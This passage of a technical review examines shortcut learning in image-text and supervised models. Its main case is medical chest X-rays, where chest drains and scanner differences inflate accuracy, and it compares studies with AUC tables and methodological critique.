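It isn't clear how much the named shortcuts contribute. In a separate test on the shifted versions of ImageNet, Kim and colleagues applied the penalty to captions with no added phrases, and average accuracy rose from 60.6 to 63.2 percent. Adding random words gave 63.8 percent, and background phrases gave 64.2. Most of the gain therefore came from keeping the model close to the original CLIP. They didn't repeat this test on Waterbirds, where the phrases might matter more. CaRot, which also preserves earlier behaviour, nearly matched StarFT on the shifted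 sets but was 13 points behind on the worst Waterbirds group.

The penalty can't fully explain that result, because it keeps the model's probabilities close to CLIP's, and CLIP was worse on this group. StarFT also has to run the original model alongside the new one during training. A stronger penalty lowers ImageNet accuracy from 83.0 percent at λ = 0.1 to 82.4 percent at λ = 1, but raises average accuracy on the shifted sets from 63.1 to 64.9 percent.

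### Correcting parts of an image

Describing shortcuts in words works only for those a person or a language model can think of. In *RaVL* (2024), Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues look for shortcuts in the images instead. Their method divides images into regions, groups similar regions and finds the groups that contribute to a fine-tuned model's zero-shot errors. It then fine-tunes the model with a loss that directs it towards the relevant regions and away from the misleading ones. *RaVL* reports better worst-group accuracy than earlier methods in direct tests on shortcuts.

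This approach is well suited to a letter in the corner of an X-ray, which occupies its own region, but less suited to a particular scanner's contrast, which affects every region. It also needs images on which the shortcut causes errors. If every diseased patient in the available data has the letter and no healthy patient does, the model makes no errors that would reveal the shortcut.

### Newer encoders

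SigLIP 2, which Google released in 2025, is newer than most of the image-text models in these experiments. In the current version of their study, Hwang and colleagues report that it lost 25.7 points after ordinary fine-tuning with SGD, compared with 21.3 for the first SigLIP. Averaging the weights reduced SigLIP 2's drop to 7.3 points, and penalizing changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier learning reduced it to 3.1. They tried the gentler AdamW settings on CLIP models but report no results with them for SigLIP 2, so it may lose much less in normal use.

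*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compares SigLIP 2 with ordinary CLIP and with Robust CLIP, a version fine-tuned to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to an image. SigLIP 2 was consistently more robust on naturally difficult images, while Robust CLIP often did worse than ordinary CLIP. Training a model to resist one type of artificial change can therefore make it more vulnerable to natural ones. The study attributes most of CLIP's failures to relying too much on "local textual artifacts". However, it mostly kept the image encoders frozen and trained small added modules for each task, so it doesn't show how robust SigLIP 2 would be if the whole network were fine-tuned.

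## Chest drains and hospital signatures in medical image-text models

Radiology reports often mention the real shortcuts in hospital images, though they never mentioned the letters that Palepu and Beam printed on X-rays. The best-studied example is the chest drain, the tube that treats a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). A drain usually means that someone has already diagnosed the collapsed lung, so a network that relies on drains will do worst on patients whose collapsed lung nobody has noticed yet.

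### Treated and untreated patients

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a DenseNet-121 trained on NIH's public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its errors, noticed that many of the cases of pneumothorax (collapsed lung) it missed were in patients without chest drains, and labelled the test images for drains so the team could score the two groups separately. The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one. Its positive predictions were correct 90 percent of the time for patients with a drain and 60 percent of the time for patients without one.

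The problem did not show in the overall score because about 80 percent of the pneumothorax patients in the test set had drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that an untreated collapsed lung can kill, whereas a treated one is usually harmless, so the network was worst at the cases that mattered most. A simple clustering algorithm could have revealed the problem without any drain labels. When it grouped the pneumothorax patients by the network's internal vectors, 17 percent of the patients in a high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84 percent in a low-error one.

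In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with networks trained on CheXpert. Each test set combined 300 X-rays showing neither pneumothorax nor a drain with 300 showing pneumothorax. The sets differed only in the share of pneumothorax patients with drains. The table gives the average AUCs for their smallest and largest training sets.

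| Training images | Tested on | Half with drains | All with drains | None with drains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | CheXpert | 0.743 | 0.802 | 0.698 |
| 24,000 | CheXpert | 0.810 | 0.847 | 0.767 |
| 4,000 | NIH | 0.677 | 0.753 | 0.582 |
| 24,000 | NIH | 0.744 | 0.811 | 0.655 |

Training on six times as much data raised every score but narrowed the gap between treated and untreated patients by only about two points. With 24,000 training images, the networks scored higher on treated patients from another hospital (0.811) than on untreated patients from the training hospital (0.767).

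Part of the gap could come from the size of the collapse rather than the drain. Large collapses are easier to see and more likely to need a drain, although the lung may have partly re-expanded by the time of the X-ray. But *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that classifiers gave a higher probability of pneumothorax to images with drains even among patients who didn't have pneumothorax, which the size of the collapse can't explain.

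### Shortcuts that the reports mention

Radiologists comment on the chest tubes they see, so Palepu and Beam's hope that a network would ignore whatever the reports leave out doesn't apply to drains. A typical report might note a chest tube on the right and a small remaining pneumothorax. CheXzero, a widely used image-text model, learned from 377,110 X-rays and their raw reports, according to *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images via self-supervised learning*. Its training therefore rewarded the image encoder for detecting drains, both because they help predict the word "pneumothorax" and because the reports describe them.

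Mentioning the chest tube could also help, because a model that can match the tube in the image to the words "chest tube" gains less from matching it to "pneumothorax". Reports on patients who still have a chest tube but whose pneumothorax has resolved would train the model to separate the two. Xue and colleagues' example of captions that mention bare trees works the same way. Theory alone doesn't settle which effect is larger, so this has to be tested on real images.

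### Six image-text models on drains

Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six published models without fine-tuning. For each disease, they compared an image's similarity to two text prompts, "Chest [disease name]" and "Chest No Findings". They measured general performance on 8,950 MIMIC-CXR test images and studied drains on the NIH test set.

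The first two columns of numbers in the table give AUCs for detecting disease in the MIMIC-CXR images. The last two give AUCs for classifiers trained to predict the patient's sex from the image vectors.

| Model | Average of six findings | Pneumothorax | Sex, linear classifier | Sex, small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
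| CheXzero | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| BioViL-T | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| BioViL | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| CXR-CLIP | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Sourget and colleagues compared the models' performance on images with and without drains using an adjusted area under the precision-recall curve, which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. Five of the six models scored between 0.09 and 0.30 higher on images with drains. The exception, CXR-CLIP, ranked the MIMIC-CXR pneumothorax patients slightly worse than chance. Its result doesn't suggest robustness, because a model that can't detect a disease has little accuracy to lose when the drain is missing.

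Nobody had trained a new head for this task, so the gap must come from pretraining or from differences between the patients. Training on reports evidently doesn't guarantee that a model handles treated and untreated patients equally well. But the team didn't test a supervised network on the same images, and their scores aren't on the same scale as the AUCs in the earlier drain studies. The image-text models could therefore rely on drains either more or less than supervised networks do.

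The calibration results are harder to connect to drains. If a model is calibrated, about 30 percent of the patients it gives a 30 percent risk have the condition. All six models were badly calibrated, MedImageInsight the least so. Three of them (MedCLIP, CheXzero and CXR-CLIP) gave nearly every image a probability around 0.5, probably because of how the team turned similarities into probabilities. If the two similarities are 0.35 and 0.25 and there is no temperature to magnify the difference, the probability is 1/(1 + e^−0.1) = 0.52. With a temperature of 0.01, it would be above 0.99. The temperature doesn't change how patients are ranked, so MedCLIP could have a good AUC and still be useless for judging an individual's risk.

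Performance also differed between age groups. Differences by sex and race were smaller, except for Asian patients, whose results varied widely because few of them had each disease. The scores for patients aged 18 to 25 were uncertain for the same reason.

*Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision* (2024) notes that X-ray reports don't routinely state a patient's sex, age or weight, and proposes that encoders trained on reports may therefore fail to capture them. A linear classifier predicting sex from the vectors of RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on images alone, reached 99.6 percent. In Sourget's tests, a linear classifier did much worse on the vectors of MedCLIP and BioViL-T, which fits the proposal. But a small neural network recovered sex from all six encoders with an AUC of at least 0.86, so the information was still there, in a form that a linear classifier can't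 easily use. As Sourget and colleagues stress, this doesn't prove that the models use a patient's sex to predict disease.

### Reading MedCLIP layer by layer

Pedersen and colleagues looked for shortcuts inside MedCLIP, which had the highest average score of the six. MedCLIP's training compares images and texts by the medical concepts they share, instead of using CLIP's standard loss, so it can also use images without paired reports.

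The team froze MedCLIP's image encoder, a ResNet-50, and attached 17 linear classifiers, one after each of its 16 blocks and one at the end. They trained the classifiers only to predict disease, not to detect drains or identify the X-ray machine, so the experiment doesn't directly show which layers encode those features. Instead, the team measured the confidence of the predictions at each depth, defined as the distance between the predicted probability and 0.5.

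On the NIH images, confidence in pneumothorax stayed low until block 13. It then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients with pneumothorax. For patients without it, confidence stayed below 0.25 but was higher in those with drains than in those without. Pedersen and colleagues take this as a sign that the drain shortcut emerges in the late layers. Earlier work by Boland and colleagues found the same pattern for red squares added to images, whereas added noise affected confidence in early layers.

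The curves have other possible explanations. Confidence also rose late for pneumothorax patients without drains, so block 13 may be where a collapsed lung becomes detectable. Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 also count as equally confident, so greater confidence about healthy patients with drains could mean that the drain pushed the prediction either towards pneumothorax or away from it.

The last classifier had an AUC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without. This gap of 0.028 is weak evidence of whether the classifier relies on drains, because the healthy patients in the MedCLIP experiment's drain group had drains too, and AUC doesn't change when a shortcut raises every score by the same amount. The gap also isn't comparable to the 0.08 that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found on CheXpert, because they compared both treated and untreated patients with people who had no drain.

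The drain labels were also unreliable. For patients without a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), they came from an automatic detector built by Sourget's team, which labelled 10,494 of 22,931 test images, or 46 percent, as having a drain. That seems far too many, even though doctors also use drains for other conditions. The detector also missed drains. When Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images, they found drains in three that were labelled as having none.

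### A shortcut from the X-ray machine

The same experiment's results for PadChest are better evidence of a shortcut. PadChest is a collection of X-rays from a hospital in Alicante, Spain, taken on machines made by Philips and Imaging Dynamics. In the training data, pneumothorax was almost eight times as common in Philips images as in Imaging Dynamics images, whereas enlarged hearts were about equally common in both.

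| Disease | Sick patients in test set, Philips | Sick patients in test set, Imaging Dynamics | AUC within Philips | AUC within Imaging Dynamics | AUC, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 957 of 10,800 | 909 of 10,970 | 0.893 | 0.917 | 0.905 |
| Pneumothorax | 78 of 10,800 | 4 of 10,970 | 0.801 | 0.852 | 0.875 |

For enlarged hearts, the overall AUC lies between the AUCs for the two machines. For pneumothorax, it is higher than both, as it was for the pneumonia classifier trained at two hospitals, so the extra accuracy must come from comparing patients across machines. Nearly half of the pairs used to compute the overall AUC consist of a sick Philips patient and a healthy Imaging Dynamics patient. To be consistent with the published scores, the classifier must have ranked between 94 and 99 percent of those pairs correctly, compared with only 80 percent when both patients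 came from the Philips machine.

So the frozen encoder represented something that differs between the machines, and a linear classifier used it once the training data made it useful. The difference may come from the patients rather than the machines. Perhaps staff used the Philips machine for sicker patients, who lay in a different position or had more tubes. The classifier may also have used the "R" in the corner of the Imaging Dynamics images. Confidence for pneumothorax jumped at block 3, which would fit a shortcut spread across the whole image, such as scanner noise, but Pedersen and colleagues don't consider the curves sufficient to rule out the letter. The exact figures are also uncertain because there were only 82 sick patients.

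### Source information without hospital names

Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, used OpenI, a public collection of X-rays and reports, to look for traces of an image's origin. Because OpenI doesn't record which hospital took each image, they trained linear classifiers on frozen image vectors to predict two substitutes: a broad grouping taken from the collection's directories and the particular folder that held the image. No patient or examination appeared in both the training and test data, so the classifiers couldn't succeed by recognising a patient.

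The classifiers could recover these source proxies, so the encoder represents some differences between images filed in different places. Those differences could come from hospitals or scanners, but they could also come from how someone sorted the files. The result is therefore weaker evidence than that of Zech and colleagues, whose network identified hospitals they knew by name. It also doesn't show that the model relies on an image's source for diagnosis, because the team didn't test whether changing the source would change the diagnosis.

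Removing the source information made disease detection worse. Normalising each image's features separately lowered the source classifiers' accuracy the most but also hurt disease detection the most. Training the encoder to make a source classifier fail removed less information and did less harm. The features that reveal the source may overlap with signs of disease, in which case no method could remove all the source information without losing some of the information about disease.

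The team also compared two ways of pretraining a ResNet-18. One used ImageNet labels. The other used chest X-rays without labels or reports, with BYOL, a method that trains a network to produce matching representations of two altered copies of an image. The team then trained both networks on NIH labels and tested them on CheXpert.

| Starting point | AUC, new head only | AUC, last block and head trained |
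|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| BYOL on chest X-rays | 0.87 | 0.88 |

If the difference is real, pretraining on images alone can improve performance at another hospital, so a similar gain from image-text pretraining would not prove that the text helped. This matters for Palepu and Beam's experiment because part of the loss also matched two altered copies of each X-ray. But BYOL and ImageNet training used different images as well as different methods, and the comparison included no image-text encoder.

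Bouaziz and colleagues also state that they no longer have the results of individual training runs, so they report no margins of error and don't claim statistical significance. A supplementary test of 13 image networks on CheXpert labels is another reason for caution, because average AUCs were between 0.48 and 0.51, about what guessing would give. The team warns against comparing this test with the main one, but doesn't explain why the networks performed so poorly.

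The image-text models were also weak. The best one ranked the correct report first among 15,000 PadChest entries only 0.15 percent of the time. That is well above chance, and some entries had interchangeable text, but models that match images to reports this poorly provide little evidence about what successful image-text training does to source information.

### The closest comparison on a real shortcut

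*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of supervised and image-text encoders on drains. Kina and Petersen built a training set from CheXpert in which 75 percent of pneumothorax patients and 25 percent of the others had a drain. In their aligned test set, only the pneumothorax patients had drains, and in the reversed set, only the healthy patients did.

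They fine-tuned every layer of a DenseNet-121 pretrained on ImageNet labels. They also trained small heads on two frozen medical encoders, MedImageInsight and Google's MedSigLIP, both pretrained on images and text. The fourth column of the table estimates how strongly a drain affected the scores relative to the disease, using the same bell-curve conversion as for Palepu and Beam's letters. The last two columns show the results of Kina and Petersen's proposed correction.

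| Classifier | Aligned | Reversed | Effect of drain divided by effect of disease | Aligned, corrected | Reversed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, all layers trained | 0.995 | 0.226 | 1.8 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP, frozen | 0.893 | 0.568 | 0.8 | 0.757 | 0.874 |
| MedImageInsight, frozen | 0.898 | 0.642 | 0.6 | 0.730 | 0.893 |

The drain influenced the DenseNet's predictions more than the disease did, but this was not true of the two image-text classifiers. Palepu and Beam's result predicts a difference in this direction, and here the shortcut comes from hospital practice. The CheXpert test sets were small, with only 25 patients for each combination of disease and drain, so a reversed AUC of 0.568 has a 95 percent margin of about ±0.16. That margin is too wide to tell the two frozen encoders apart, but sampling error of that size would not explain the DenseNet's score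 of 0.226.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of text. Training could adapt all of the DenseNet's layers to the drain, while the other encoders were frozen. The DenseNet also had no earlier training on medical images. A frozen DenseNet might have relied on drains less, and a fully fine-tuned MedSigLIP might have relied on them more. The results also depended on the dataset. On a second collection, SIIM-ACR, with more than three times as many training images, the same kind of DenseNet scored 0.496 on the reversed set, not far below MedSigLIP's score on CheXpert.

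The correction treats the shortcut as a calibration problem. If half the training patients are sick, 75 percent of those with drains have pneumothorax, compared with 25 percent of those without. A classifier that fits these data builds the difference into its predictions. Dividing the predicted odds by 3 for patients with drains and multiplying them by 3 for patients without undoes this. A prediction of 60 percent becomes 33 percent with a drain and 82 percent without. Kina and Petersen fit a more flexible version of this correction to each group, using validation images weighted so that sick and healthy patients count equally.

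The correction raised the DenseNet's reversed AUC from 0.226 to 0.73 without changing the encoder, so the network had learned to recognise collapsed lungs even though the drain dominated its predictions. For the two frozen encoders, it seems to have overcorrected, since both did better on the reversed set than on the aligned one. The correction also requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain, so a person or another network has to check. Retraining the last layer on balanced data, which worked well on Waterbirds, helped less here, raising the reversed AUC to 0.452 for the DenseNet, 0.630 for MedSigLIP and 0.689 for MedImageInsight.

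Another comparison suggests the opposite. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to add one disease at a time to normal chest X-rays, then checked whether a model's predictions for other diseases also rose. Adding a different disease raised the pneumonia and edema predictions of ELIXR-B, an encoder trained with reports, by 58 to 75 percentile points. The predictions of a supervised network trained only on NIH images changed less. However, the models differed in much more than their use of text. The image generator also often enlarged the heart when asked for something else, so some of the extra predictions were correct.

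### The experiment nobody has published

No published study seems to have trained image-text, image-only and label-supervised encoders on the same X-rays and then tested how much each relies on a natural shortcut. Two benchmarks from 2026 each cover part of this design. One, *From Adults to Children* (Inácio, Proença and Neves, 2026), trained all three kinds of encoder further on adult X-rays and tested them on children's. Every model lost more than 10 points, with the best AUCs falling from about 0.92 to about 0.78. But the encoders were pretrained on different images, and children's chests differ from adults' in ways unrelated to shortcuts.

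In *Does Vision-Language Pretraining Granularity Matter?*, Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra (2026) did match the pretraining, training the same vision transformer from scratch on the same 100,000 MIMIC-CXR examinations with nine different objectives. They then froze each encoder and trained new heads for each task. However, all nine objectives used text, and none of the tasks tested for shortcuts. Adding one encoder trained on labels and another trained on images alone, and testing all of them on aligned and reversed drains, would supply the missing comparison. Without that comparison, the advantage of the frozen encoders in Kina and Petersen's test could come from the reports, from earlier training on medical images or simply from being frozen.
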